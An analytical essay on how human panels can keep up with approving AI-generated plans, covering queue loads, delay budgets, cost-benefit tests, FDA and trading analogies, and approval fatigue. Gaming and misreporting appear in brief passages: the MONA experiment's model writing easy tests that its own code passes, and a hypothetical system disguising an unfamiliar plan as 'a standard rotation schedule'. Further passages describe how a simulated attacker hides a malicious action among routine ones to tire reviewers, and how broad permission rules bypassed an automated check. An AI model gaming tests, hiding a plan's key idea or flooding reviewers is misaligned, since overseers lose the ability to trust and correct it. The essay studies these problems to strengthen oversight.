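Doubling the number of panels lets approvals keep up with the flow of plans for another four months, and so does a tutor that halves the hours per plan. An organisation that went from one panel to ten would gain about 13 months, and would then need twenty panels to gain four more. No organisation can keep hiring at that rate for long, and a tutor can't keep halving the time it takes a person to work through a dozen cases. If the flow of plans keeps doubling, teaching will eventually have to apply to a shrinking share of them.

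The load may be lower than this, because only plans with unfamiliar concepts need teaching. If one plan in five has them, only that fifth counts towards the load, plus a little for reading the other summaries. But a lower starting load only postpones the problem, and a panel that started at 8% instead of 40% would still be full in a bit under fifteen months.

### How fast real flows are growing

The closest published figures to a flow of plans are counts of computer code. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day into the company's shared codebase in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Output per engineer was flat until the end of 2024, so after that it doubled about every six months. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the merged code.

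Anthropic warns that the eightfold increase in lines of code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since it measures quantity rather than quality. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with AI as without it, and the company suspects that even this was somewhat high. But someone still has to review the extra lines, whether or not they were worth writing.

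Human review of code has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic, and the company uses Amdahl's law to explain why. It also describes an explosion of new ideas, initiatives and tools, far more than its staff can pursue. These are closer to a flow of plans than lines of code are, but Anthropic doesn't say how many there are.

An automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed code changes before anyone merges them. When Anthropic tested it on past changes, it would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. That is impressive, since good engineers had missed those bugs, and the reviewer could save overseers a lot of time on ordinary defects. But it would have missed the other two-thirds, and finding a bug doesn't teach anyone the concept behind it.

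The growth extends beyond one company. GitHub, where most of the world's software developers store and share their code, recorded about one billion saved changes in 2025. By the middle of 2026 it was recording 275 million a week, or roughly 14 billion a year.

Figures from open-source AI projects offer a better comparison because they count proposals. A *pull request* is a proposed change to a project's code, which someone with authority over the project usually has to accept. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) analyses pull requests to 2,135 repositories (each holding the code for one project) belonging to 224 organisations. The total rose from about 134,000 in the last quarter of 2025 to 285,000 in the second quarter of 2026, a doubling time of about five and a half months.

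Some of that increase came from more projects becoming active. The number of repositories with at least five pull requests in the quarter rose from 825 to 1,152. Pull requests per active repository rose from about 163 to 247, a rate that would double them in around ten months. That rate is probably the better guide to how fast one organisation's own flow might grow.

| Measure of the flow | Approximate doubling time | Time for a panel at 40% load to fill |
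|---|---|---|
| Plans, in the invented example | 4 months | 5 months |
| Pull requests to open-source AI projects | 5.5 months | 7 months |
| Code merged per Anthropic engineer | 6 months | 8 months |
| Pull requests per active repository | 10 months | 13 months |

The number of likely reviewers grew much more slowly. Bodkin and colleagues also counted active "insiders", contributors with a formal role in a project, who are the most likely to review other people's changes. Excluding accounts that submit changes in bulk, the number of insiders rose by only 17% over the same six months. Pull requests per insider rose from about 45 in the last quarter of 2025 to 81 in the second quarter of 2026. If every pull request had needed the same amount of review, each insider's load would have risen by 80%.

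### What the reviewers did instead of falling behind

There is some sign that this rapid rise in load led to long queues. The share of pull requests merged within eight weeks fell from 72% to 57%, although this could also mean that more of the proposals were bad. The larger change was in how closely people reviewed pull requests.

Another person reviewed roughly 80% of changes without detectable AI involvement, a share that stayed steady from early 2024 to mid-2026. The rate for changes with traces of AI was usually lower, by a median of eight percentage points, but that gap disappeared when Bodkin and colleagues weighted projects by their number of contributors. An auditor who checked only whether someone had reviewed each change would have seen little wrong.

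Meanwhile, human reviewers left far fewer comments per line of code. In early 2024, they left about four per thousand lines. By June 2026, the rate had fallen to 46% of that level on changes with no trace of AI, and to 36% on changes with some trace. The median regular contributor was by then submitting about 17,700 lines a quarter, up from 6,300. This suggests that the number of comments per contributor stayed about the same or rose by at most a third, though the estimate is rough because the two sets of figures cover somewhat different code. This is about what we would expect if reviewers had a fixed amount of attention and spread it over more code.

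Accounts that submit changes in bulk got the least review. Bodkin and colleagues identified 42 accounts that had merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter. People reviewed about half of these accounts' changes in early 2024, but only 24% in March 2026. In projects that were active throughout the study, the share fell less, to around 40%. The only criterion was volume, so AI may not have written everything these accounts submitted.

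Fewer comments don't prove that reviewers understood less. Automated reviewers may have caught the small errors that people used to point out, and some of the new lines were in program-generated files that nobody needs to read. The study also detected AI only where it left a trace, in about 17% of pull requests by the end, so some changes in the "no trace" group surely involved AI too. Bodkin and colleagues say the decline suggests reduced attention, which seems about right.

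This is a warning about what a busy panel will do under teach-then-approve. According to the queue formula, the panel can shorten a ten-week wait by taking fewer plans or spending fewer hours on each. If it quietly cuts its review from twelve hours to six, the average time to decision at 2.4 plans a week drops from ten weeks to under three days. This requires no hiring, and every plan still has three signatures. Attention also tends to decline when people approve one thing after another, even without a backlog. An organisation that tracks only waiting times would count the faster decisions as a success, so it should also track hours per plan and scores on the overseers' tests.

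Twelve hours per plan might be too few to begin with. Bodkin and colleagues propose oral examinations of whether AI researchers understand their own work. They estimate that a trial of 22 examinations would take the auditors about 1,000 hours, or 45 hours per examination, including choosing what to examine, preparing questions and holding the meeting. No laboratory has run the trial yet, so this is a planning estimate. But if plans for AI research took 45 hours each, the panel, working 30 hours a week, could decide only two every three weeks.

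### Longer tasks and the number of plans

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, publishes the best-known measure of AI progress, the length of task that models can complete. Its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months. It would be a mistake to put 3.6 into the growth formula and conclude that a panel at 40% load has less than five months left.

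But the formula needs a number of plans, and METR measures how long tasks are rather than how many of them people give to a model. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes, researchers estimate how long each task takes a human expert, then fit a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from that length. The model's *time horizon* is the length at which it succeeds half the time. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks.

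Longer tasks could reduce the number of plans. Say an organisation gives its AI systems work each week that would take people 1,000 hours. That makes 100 plans to approve if each task is ten hours long, and 50 if each is twenty. The number of plans rises only if the total work grows faster than the length of the tasks. The pull requests suggest that this has been happening in open-source AI projects, where people could have used better models to submit fewer, larger changes but submitted many more.

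Fewer plans wouldn't necessarily mean less teaching. A plan for twenty hours of work probably depends on more unfamiliar concepts than a plan for ten. If it depends on twice as many, the overseers need twice as many hours of teaching, and their total teaching time depends on the total amount of work, however the AI divides it into plans. So an organisation would do better to forecast new concepts per month than plans per month. It could start by sampling thirty recent plans and counting the concepts that the overseers did not know.

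METR's trend is fairly solid for what it measures. ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The horizons themselves were less certain. A systematic error in the human times as large as the usual spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

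But the doublings may not all be equally hard. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for AI. Extending a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

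In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Naam (2026) compared extrapolations from METR's chart with data from OpenAI and Google on the length of real tasks that their models complete 80% of the time. The extrapolated lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. A large gap isn't surprising, because benchmark tasks are tidier than ordinary work. Models can still be improving very quickly on both. A company's own records are a better basis for staffing a panel than extrapolations from the chart.

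Software is also more the exception than the rule, according to Reid and colleagues, because a program can check the output and errors surface quickly. They say AI agents currently struggle most where nothing can verify the result at once, such as in law or long-term planning. A hospital's flow of plans might therefore grow more slowly than a software company's, but its overseers can't rely on an automatic check to catch bad plans.

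### Setting a delay budget

How long a wait is too long depends on what the wait costs. A *delay budget* is the longest wait an organisation can accept before a rival's lead costs it more than the review is worth. If each week of delay costs the same amount, then

delay budget = value of the review / cost of a week's delay

A hypothetical software company's AI proposes a new way to store customers' records. Teaching the overseers raises the chance of catching a disastrous flaw by two percentage points, and the disaster would cost $5 million, so the teaching is worth about $100,000. If the company loses $25,000 a week in sales to a rival while it waits, its delay budget is four weeks. The two percentage points are the weakest number, because nobody has measured how many more flaws overseers catch after learning a plan's concepts. A company could estimate the improvement by planting flaws in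 old plans and comparing how many taught and untaught overseers catch.

Some weeks of delay can cost more than others. If the company is twelve weeks ahead of its rival and earns most of its money from being first, a short delay costs little, but the cost jumps when the lead runs out. (In Kokotajlo's scenario of an AI project that reaches an explosive threshold, being 100 days late loses everything.) All the approvals that hold up the release have to fit within the lead. If six plans need approval one after another, four weeks each would take 24 weeks, twice the lead. Each approval can take two weeks at most, and less if the company wants to keep some of its lead.

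A company can estimate its lead from how long rivals took to match its last few products. The leading AI developers may have almost no lead. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) gives Google's new model 59 points on an index of coding agents, against 58 for each of two Anthropic models, and the Google model costs about half as much per task as either. A developer with no lead has to consider how much it would lose by releasing something a few weeks late.

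The gaps between releases help to estimate how far a delay would set a company back. Neon, released on 18 November 2026, was Google's fourth model in seven weeks. The three gaps between those releases averaged a little over two weeks. At that pace, a two-week delay would leave a company about one release behind where it would otherwise have been.

This is less serious than it sounds. On Artificial Analysis' broader intelligence index, Neon scored one point more than Google's previous model, Carbon. It was also about 17% cheaper per task at standard prices and took about 40% less time. If Google had held Neon back for two weeks, its customers would have spent that time with a slightly weaker, slower and more expensive model. Other releases bring bigger gains, so a company should use the average gain over several releases. But frequent releases don't by themselves make the delay budget small,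 and they can reduce the loss from each missed slot.

It also matters whether approving one model delays work on the next. If Google spent two weeks approving each model but could work on the next one meanwhile, it could still release a model about every two weeks, each two weeks late. If it had to finish each approval before starting the next model, it would release models about half as often. The teaching takes equally long in both cases, so the much greater delay in the second comes from how the company organises its work.

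A delay budget can go out of date quickly. METR estimated that Anthropic's progress on a benchmark index had become 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, though it was unsure of the cause, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). If a rival sped up by that much, a lead that once took it twelve weeks to close would last just over six. A company that still allowed two weeks for each of six approvals would lose its lead about halfway through them.

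Once there is a budget, the queue formula gives the highest load a panel can carry:

highest load = 1 − S / (delay budget)

With a budget of two weeks, the 30-hour panel can run at no more than 80% load, or two plans a week. Decisions then take two weeks on average, but in this model 37% take longer than that. To decide nine plans in ten within two weeks, the panel can accept only about 1.35 a week. If laboratory tests take up one of the two weeks for each plan, the panel can accept at most 1.5 plans a week and still meet the budget on average.

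| What the panel has to achieve | Most plans per week | Time to reach that flow from 1 plan a week, if plans double every 4 months | The same, if plans double every 10 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average decision within two weeks | 2 | 4 months | 10 months |
| The same, including a week in the laboratory | 1.5 | 2.3 months | 6 months |
| Nine decisions in ten within two weeks, no laboratory | 1.35 | 1.7 months | 4 months |

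A panel that is idle more than half the time today may have two to ten months before it misses a two-week budget, assuming every plan needs the full twelve hours of review.

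## Choosing which decisions are worth the delay

A panel with more plans than hours has to choose which plans to learn about. Teaching is worthwhile when the expected loss it avoids is greater than the cost of the delay plus the cost of the lesson:

p × (c₁ − c₀) × L > D + T

Here *p* is the share of plans that are bad, *L* is the loss when a bad plan goes ahead, and *D* and *T* are the costs of the delay and the teaching. Overseers catch a share *c₀* of the bad plans without teaching and *c₁* with it.

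Suppose that 2% of a company's plans are bad. Untaught overseers catch 20% of those, taught overseers catch 70%, and each bad plan that gets through costs $50 million. Teaching is worth 0.02 × 0.5 × $50 million, or $500,000 per plan. If it delays the plan by five days at $60,000 a day, and the lesson costs $20,000, the total cost is $320,000, so the company should teach its overseers first. If a bad plan would cost only $5 million, teaching is worth $50,000, and the company should let overseers approve plans based on a summary.

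| Input | Value in the example | Teaching stops paying if it is |
|---|---|---|
| Share of plans that are bad | 2% | below 1.3% |
| Share of bad plans that taught overseers catch | 70% | below 52% |
| Loss from a bad plan | $50 million | below $32 million |
| Length of the delay | 5 days | above 8 days |
| Cost of a day's delay | $60,000 | above $96,000 |

The formula leaves out the cost of rejecting good plans by mistake. An untaught overseer may turn down a good plan because its strangeness makes them uneasy, and the company then loses the plan's value. If a good plan is worth $1 million and teaching cuts mistaken rejections from 10% to 4%, that adds about $59,000 to the value of teaching, enough to pay for almost one more day of delay.

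Other safeguards reduce the value of teaching. The figure for *p* should be the share of plans that are still bad after every other check. If an automated reviewer removes half of the bad plans before the overseers see them, teaching is worth $250,000, which no longer covers its cost. But the reviewer may miss the flaws that depend on an unfamiliar concept, and for those flaws the gap between taught and untaught overseers could be wider than 50 points.

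### The inputs that are hardest to know

A company can usually estimate the costs of delay and teaching from its own records, at least to within a factor of two. The chance that a plan is bad is much harder to estimate, because a good track record proves less than people expect. The medical director's AI system had forty proposals in a row turn out well. Even if 7% of its plans were bad, a run like that would happen about one time in twenty. To be equally confident that fewer than 1.3% of its plans are bad, the figure in the table, she would need about 230 plans in a row to turn out well, all similar to the new one, and she would need to be sure she had noticed any failures.

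The size of the loss causes a different problem, because the typical loss can be far smaller than the average. Suppose nine out of ten bad plans cost $5 million each and the tenth costs $455 million. The average loss is $50 million, which is high enough that the company should teach its overseers. But a manager who remembers only the last few failures will probably put $5 million into the formula and conclude that teaching is a waste of money.

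The improvement in the catch rate is still the least certain input, but the company only needs to judge whether taught overseers would catch more than 52% of the bad plans. Testing them on a few dozen old plans with planted flaws might be enough to tell.

Because these inputs are guesses, wishful thinking can bias them. Someone who wants the plan to go ahead soon can make teaching look not worth the delay by halving two of them, so someone without a project waiting on the decision should estimate the loss.

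### Sorting decisions by stakes, reversibility, rarity and time

Nobody will do this calculation for every plan. It is more practical to sort decisions into a few groups in advance, using properties people can judge quickly.

Whether a decision is worth delaying to teach the overseers depends on its stakes, reversibility, rarity and urgency. A mistake does more harm when the stakes are higher. Being able to undo a plan quickly limits the harm, provided that somebody notices the problem. Resistance to an antibiotic, for example, might take months to show up, and nobody can recall the bacteria. Teaching is more worthwhile for rare decisions, because they add little to the panel's load and have no useful track record. Some decisions lose all their value within minutes, which may leave no time for teaching.

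| Decision | Loss if it is bad | Can people undo it? | How often | Time available | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternate two antibiotics in intensive care | Severe | No | Once a year | Weeks | Teach first |
| Move all customer records, then delete the old copies | Severe | Until the deletion | Every few years | Weeks | Start the move, teach before the deletion |
| Change the layout of a web page | Small | Yes, in minutes | Daily | Hours | Check automatically, review a sample |
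| Cut an infected computer off from the network | Moderate | Yes | Weekly | Seconds | Approve a rule in advance |

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* similarly sorts the actions of its coding agent, Claude Code, into three tiers. Claude can read and search files freely, because that changes nothing. It can also edit files inside the user's project without asking, because people can review and undo the edits using the project's version history. Everything else, such as running commands or changing files outside the project, goes to an automated check that blocks actions it classifies as dangerous.

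The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires companies to get permission before making a major change to how they manufacture an approved drug, but they can make many smaller changes while the agency is still reviewing them. According to FDA's *Performance Report to Congress*, companies submitted 1,667 manufacturing changes that needed prior approval in the 2025 fiscal year and 1,787 that didn't, compared with only 157 applications for new products. If the agency had required prior approval for every manufacturing change, about twice as many would have held up production.

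People disagree about which group a decision belongs in. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) had a language model label 125 actions by coding agents while playing three kinds of reviewer. The cautious reviewer called 45 of them safe, and the pragmatic one 87. Human reviewers might agree more than these imitations did, but an organisation should still write its groups down with examples, and shouldn't let the system that proposes a plan choose the plan's group.

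### Drug approval, where people pay for understanding

The FDA accepts long delays so that its staff can understand a drug before anyone sells it. The agency has 60 days to decide whether an application is complete enough to review. For most new drugs, it then aims to finish within six months for priority applications and ten months for standard ones. Those periods add up to 8 and 12 months, exactly the median approval times in fiscal 2025, which suggests that review time depends more on the deadlines than on the difficulty of each drug. If a company gives its overseers two weeks to learn a concept, they will probably take the full two weeks.

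The agency makes these decisions rarely enough to take such care over them. FDA's *Advancing Health Through Innovation* (2026) reports that the agency's main drug centre approved 46 novel drugs in 2025, 20 of which worked by a mechanism different from that of any existing therapy. That is about one new mechanism every two and a half weeks, for a large staff of specialists. An AI system that proposed one plan with a new concept every day would be a much heavier burden on its overseers.

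Reviewers also learn a lot before the months of formal review begin. The FDA's drug centre received over 4,500 requests for meetings in 2025 and about 12,300 protocols, many of them for drugs that no company had yet asked it to approve. In September 2025, about 700 FDA staff attended a two-day course on reviewing drugs for rare diseases. Some reviewers may have been following a drug for years by the time its application arrives. An organisation can copy this by telling its overseers which problems its AI systems are working on, so that the overseers can start studying before there is a plan to approve.

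In June 2025, the FDA announced the Commissioner's National Priority Voucher, which aimed to cut drug reviews from 10–12 months to one or two. McGovern (2026) reports in *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program* that 22 drugs received vouchers and 12 of those won approval, several at least eight months sooner than they otherwise would have. The legal standards for approval stayed the same.

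Starting earlier accounted for part of the time saved. According to *The Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Pilot Program*, the FDA asked companies to send their manufacturing information and proposed labels at least 60 days before the rest of the application. Reviewers who started on that material immediately would have had three or four months with it, rather than one or two. FDA scientists could also extend a review if they thought it necessary.

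Peter Stein, a former head of the FDA's Office of New Drugs, nevertheless called the timeline almost "an insult to the FDA reviewers", according to *DIA*, a news item from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals. In November 2026, Reuters reported that the agency had shelved the programme, although the health department says it is still running. McGovern notes that the programme had also raised suspicions that companies were getting vouchers for meeting the president's demands, such as lower prices.

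The programme provides little evidence about whether fast reviews miss more problems. Suppose that one in fifty drugs approved after a slow review is bad, compared with two in fifty after a fast review. Among twelve approvals, we would expect fewer than one bad drug either way.

Faster routes for urgent cases also tend to become widely used. Of the 46 novel drugs approved in 2025, 33 (72%) used at least one of the FDA's older programmes for speeding up development or review. That may be right for drugs, since sick people are waiting for them. But a company that lets urgent plans skip the teaching should count how many plans qualify, because if a similar share do, skipping it has become the normal procedure.

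### Electronic trading, where nobody can wait

A trading program can send thousands of orders in the time it takes a person to read one, and most would be worthless a minute later. So people approve the program's trading limits rather than each order. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's market access rule, adopted in 2010, requires brokers to have automatic controls that block an order if it would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, or if its price or size looks like a mistake.

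Overseers who set a limit still have to learn how the program behaves in a falling market, how quickly its losses could grow and whether the limit would stop them. But they can learn this before trading starts, and what they learn then applies to millions of orders.

A limit approved in advance protects people only if it works as the overseer thinks it does. On 1 August 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders in about 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The Securities and Exchange Commission found that Knight had set a $2 million limit for the account in which the unwanted positions built up, but had not connected it to any control that could stop the orders. Before the market opened, Knight's computers had also sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, and nobody acted on them. An overseer who approves rules in advance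 should therefore watch someone try to break them in a test before relying on them.

### What coding agents show about human attention

By default, Claude Code used to ask users before running most commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests but rejected 39% of the whole plans Claude presented for approval.

People clearly treat a plan as open to argument, while they mostly click through single commands. But this comparison doesn't prove that they review plans well. Most single commands are harmless, so a careful reviewer would also approve nearly all of them. People may also reject a plan because they have changed their minds or dislike its style.

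Anthropic also tested whether people notice danger. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Only 143 (13.6%) refused the command. Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands.

The testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the automated check performed the same throughout. This decline is *approval fatigue*, in which people stop paying attention to what they approve because they have approved so many things. Fatigue explains only part of the failure, since even fresh testers missed about five in six dangerous commands.

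People caught only six commands that the automated check missed, so adding human review would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Suppose one command in 10,000 would do $50,000 of damage. Using the figures above, a person's review saves an expected 68 cents per command if there is no automated check, and about 3 cents if there is one. Ten seconds of attention from a developer who earns $100 an hour costs 28 cents, before counting the interruption. So the review passes the cost-benefit test only if there is no automated check.

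These results probably understate people's performance somewhat, because the testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if a command deleted everything. Anthropic also sells the product and benefits if customers let it run for longer. Its earlier post reports a worse figure for the automated check, which missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions that Claude had attempted in real work. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly classified it as approved by the user. In both posts, Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to important systems themselves.

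Sending fewer requests to people might make them more reliable. Turan simulated a reviewer who makes no mistakes for the first 25 reviews and then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further one, down to a minimum of 20%. When the reviewer saw all 125 actions, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. When an automated filter sent only the riskiest 64% to the reviewer, 42% got through, even though the filter let some dangerous actions past. The simulation shows how more review can make a system less safe, but its result follows from the assumed fatigue, so it isn't evidence about real people. Anthropic's testers were far from perfect even at the start.

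The same simulation included an attacker who hides one malicious action among routine ones. When the filter sent 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, 50 routine actions were enough to give the attack a 40% chance of success. When it sent 26%, the attack failed until there were about 100 routine actions. A system that submits many plans could exhaust its overseers in the same way, even if no one intended it to.

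### Where attention goes when people choose for themselves

Developers are already moving their attention from single actions to plans. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them from one large technology company. Many put a lot of work into drafting a plan with the agent, because changing a design is easier than changing finished code. They rarely watched the agent while it worked.

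Approving a plan up front saves time, but this relies on the agent following it. Several developers judged the finished work largely by whether the plan had looked good. An overseer who learns the concepts behind a plan before approving it wastes her time if the system then does something else. Automated checks seem well suited to this problem, since they can consistently compare each action with the plan.

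The interviews also point to the main weakness of review without teaching. Developers tended to trust the agent most when they knew least. One said he usually had to trust the model about software libraries he had never used. Another had released a feature in a programming language he hadn't known a month earlier. He had read every line and found that the code "looked legit", but reading it all didn't make up for not knowing the concepts.

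A broader analysis of how people use Anthropic's agents, covered in The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, found that people had some involvement in 87% of the actions on simple tasks, such as editing a line of code, but only 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. This is partly because complex tasks have more steps. Still, by the cost-benefit test, an hour of human attention is usually worth the most on a complex task.

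People who had used the agent about 750 times also let it run without asking for approval in more than 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for new users. Yet they interrupted it more often, in about 9% of steps rather than 5%. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving everything to stepping in when something goes wrong, and argues against rules that would require approval of every action. The argument is sound for small, reversible actions, but stepping in works only if the person recognises that something is going wrong, which again requires the concepts.

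### Approving a class of actions in advance

When teaching overseers about each plan takes too long, they can approve a whole class of actions, as trading firms do. A hospital might let its AI system change any dose by up to 10%, as long as the dose stays within the published range. The director learns about dosing once, and thousands of decisions then need no further approval.

A new plan can fit the description of the class and still depend on something the overseer never considered. A 10% dose change is safe for most drugs but not for every patient with failing kidneys. Medical device regulators run a similar risk when they clear a device because it resembles an older one.

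Approved classes also tend to grow too wide, because broad permissions are more convenient. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a rule that let it run some commands without asking. Many of these rules permitted any program in a general-purpose language such as Python, which in practice allows almost anything. Anthropic now ignores these broad rules when its automated check is on, so that dangerous commands can't bypass the check. An organisation that approves classes should give each one an expiry date and a list of what it doesn't cover.

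### Reviewing a sample afterwards

Overseers can also let plans go ahead and study some of them later. This causes no delay, and they can take as long as they like to learn the concepts. It suits decisions that are frequent, low-stakes and reversible, such as the layout of web pages.

Sampling finds problems slowly. Suppose overseers study one plan in twenty and recognise 70% of the bad ones they study. Each bad plan then has a 3.5% chance of detection, so about 28 bad plans will get through, on average, before the overseers catch one. If 2% of plans are bad, the first catch will come after about 1,400 plans. A company can tolerate this if each mistake costs $500, but not if each costs $50 million. It can improve on this by choosing the sample according to risk and always including the first plan that uses a new concept.

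### Teaching while the reversible stages go ahead

Many plans begin with work that people can undo. The hospital could train its nurses and test its own bacteria while the director studies collateral sensitivity, as long as no patient's treatment changes before she decides. In the numerical example, if reversible work fills three of the five days of delay, the delay costs $120,000 instead of $300,000. With the $20,000 lesson, the total is $140,000, so teaching would be worthwhile for any loss above $14 million, rather than $32 million.

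This is often the best option, but someone has to know which stages are reversible. An agent can get this wrong by mistaking a system that other people depend on for a test system, which Anthropic lists among the causes of dangerous actions. Overseers may also find it harder to reject a plan after a team has spent two weeks on it. It helps to name the first irreversible step at the outset and block it automatically until the overseer has passed the test and approved the plan.

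### Asking for the best plan that overseers already understand

The remaining option is to ask the AI for a plan that needs no new concepts, and accept that it may not work as well. The medical director could ask for the best way to reduce resistant infections using only methods she knows, such as shorter courses of treatment and stricter hygiene. If that plan cut these infections by a quarter rather than a third, she might reasonably prefer it.

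The cost-benefit test can show how much performance is worth giving up. The table compares the options for the example plan by adding each one's cost to the expected loss from bad plans that overseers still miss. It assumes that overseers who know the concepts catch 70% of bad plans, even if they had to learn the concepts first.

| Option | Expected cost if a bad plan loses $50 million | Expected cost if it loses $5 million |
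|---|---|---|
| Approve on a summary | $800,000 | $80,000 |
| Teach first | $620,000 | $350,000 |
| Teach during three reversible days | $440,000 | $170,000 |
| Use a familiar plan worth $100,000 less | $400,000 | $130,000 |

When the stakes are high, the familiar plan beats teaching first if it gives up less than $320,000 of value, the cost of the teaching and delay. When the stakes are low, approval on a summary is the cheapest option in the table. The familiar plan also uses none of the panel's teaching time, a benefit the table leaves out. But the value it gives up may grow. As AI systems discover more ideas that people lack, the best familiar plan will fall further behind the best plan, and a rival that accepts unfamiliar plans will gain more from them.

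Developers can also build this preference into training. In 2025, Google DeepMind researchers proposed a method called MONA, which rewards an AI system for each step based on how promising an overseer judges it to be, rather than on how well things eventually turn out. Under ordinary training, a system can learn steps that earn rewards for reasons nobody foresaw. In one of the researchers' experiments, a model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. It learned to write easy tests that its own code would pass under ordinary training, but not under MONA, because easier tests no longer earned it a reward later.

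The drawback is that the system has no incentive to propose a good step if the overseer can't see why it is good. Overseers can reduce this problem by approving steps that resemble ones that worked before, but then they are again relying on a track record rather than understanding why the step is good.

OpenAI researchers found a similar trade-off in 2024 when they trained models to solve school mathematics problems. When they rewarded the models only for correct answers, the solutions became harder to follow, and people checking them under time pressure made nearly twice as many mistakes as they did with solutions from less heavily trained models. When the researchers trained the models to write solutions that a weaker model could verify, people also found the solutions easier to check, but the models solved fewer problems.

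A system that earns approval for familiar plans may learn to make strange plans look familiar. It could describe the alternating antibiotics as "a standard rotation schedule", which would accurately describe the drugs and their timing but hide the one idea the plan depends on. So an overseer who asks for a familiar plan should still compare her own forecast with the system's before she approves it.

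## Reusing what overseers have already learned

Each concept an overseer learns makes some later plans familiar. Once the medical director understands collateral sensitivity, the next plan that alternates antibiotics takes much less of her time, though she should refresh her memory and still has to decide. If a concept takes T hours to teach and serves n plans, and each plan also needs r hours of refreshing and d hours of deciding, then

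hours per plan = T/n + r + d

A harder concept might take 12 hours to teach, with half an hour to refresh it and an hour to decide each time it is used. If it is used for ten plans, each takes an average of 2.7 hours, including the teaching. If it is used for only one, that plan takes 13 hours, because the overseer has just learned the concept and doesn't need a refresher. An overseer with ten hours a week for reviewing could decide about three plans a month at 13 hours each, or nearly four a week at 2.7.

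| Plans the concept serves | Hours per plan |
|---|---|
| 1 | 13 |
| 2 | 7.5 |
| 5 | 3.9 |
| 10 | 2.7 |
| 50 | 1.7 |

Most of the saving comes from the first few uses. After ten plans, refreshing and deciding take up most of the time, and reuse shortens neither.

In the formula, n is the number of plans that one overseer reviews. If ten plans share a concept but the organisation spreads them over five overseers, all five have to learn it, and the time rises back to 7.5 hours per plan. Sending plans that share a concept to the same person takes less time, but the organisation then depends on her staying. Splitting the ten plans between two people takes 3.9 hours per plan, which seems reasonable for the sake of having a backup.

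### Whether new concepts keep arriving

Reuse helps only if later plans mostly depend on concepts that overseers have already learned. Nobody has measured this for AI plans, but linguists have studied a similar question about words. At the start of a text almost every word is new, and later on most words are repeats. Gustav Herdan discovered the pattern and Harold Stanley Heaps later gave it the name it goes by, Heaps' law, according to *Zipf's, Heaps' and Taylor's laws are determined by the expansion* (2018). Applied to concepts, it would be

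distinct concepts after n plans = K·n^β

where K is the number of concepts in the first plan and β sets how fast the total grows. Suppose the first plan brings three new concepts and each takes 12 hours to teach.

| β | Distinct concepts after 100 plans | New concepts in the 100th plan | Teaching for the 100th plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 30 | 0.15 | 1.8 hours |
| 0.7 | 75 | 0.53 | 6 hours |
| 0.9 | 189 | 1.7 | 20 hours |
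| 1 | 300 | 3 | 36 hours |

At β = 0.5, only about one plan in seven introduces a new concept by then. At β = 1, overseers need as much teaching for the hundredth plan as for the first.

This is only an illustration, since concepts may not behave like words. For texts, β is typically between 0.4 and 0.6, according to *Statistically Supported LLM Ingredient and Recipe Data Collection in Computational Nutrition* (2026), and researchers have found similar growth in the chemical substructures of molecules. *Zipf's Law Leads to Heaps' Law* (2010) lists two cases closer to concepts, the keywords of scientific papers and the names programmers give things in their code.

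*The dynamics of correlated novelties* (Tria, Loreto and colleagues, 2013) describes a model that suggests when the saving would disappear. Someone repeatedly draws a ball from an urn of coloured balls and puts it back with ρ more of the same colour, so familiar colours become more likely. If nobody has drawn that colour before, they also add ν + 1 balls in colours that are new to the urn, because one novelty makes others possible. When ρ is larger than ν, the number of distinct colours seen in n draws grows like n^(ν/ρ), so ν = 1 and ρ = 2 would give β = 0.5. When ν is larger, the number grows in proportion to n, and the saving would disappear.

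For AI plans, how much teaching reuse saves depends on whether a successful idea leads mostly to more plans of the same kind or mostly to new ideas. A system that adjusts drug doses probably repeats itself a lot. A system that does AI research might open up new ideas faster than it reuses old ones. If so, reuse would save the least teaching in a field where many plans are hard to judge.

Tria and colleagues also found that novelties come in clusters. In records of Wikipedia edits and song listening, related items appeared closer together than they did after the researchers shuffled the order. A panel may therefore get several related new concepts in one month and none for the next three, which would lengthen the queue in the busy month.

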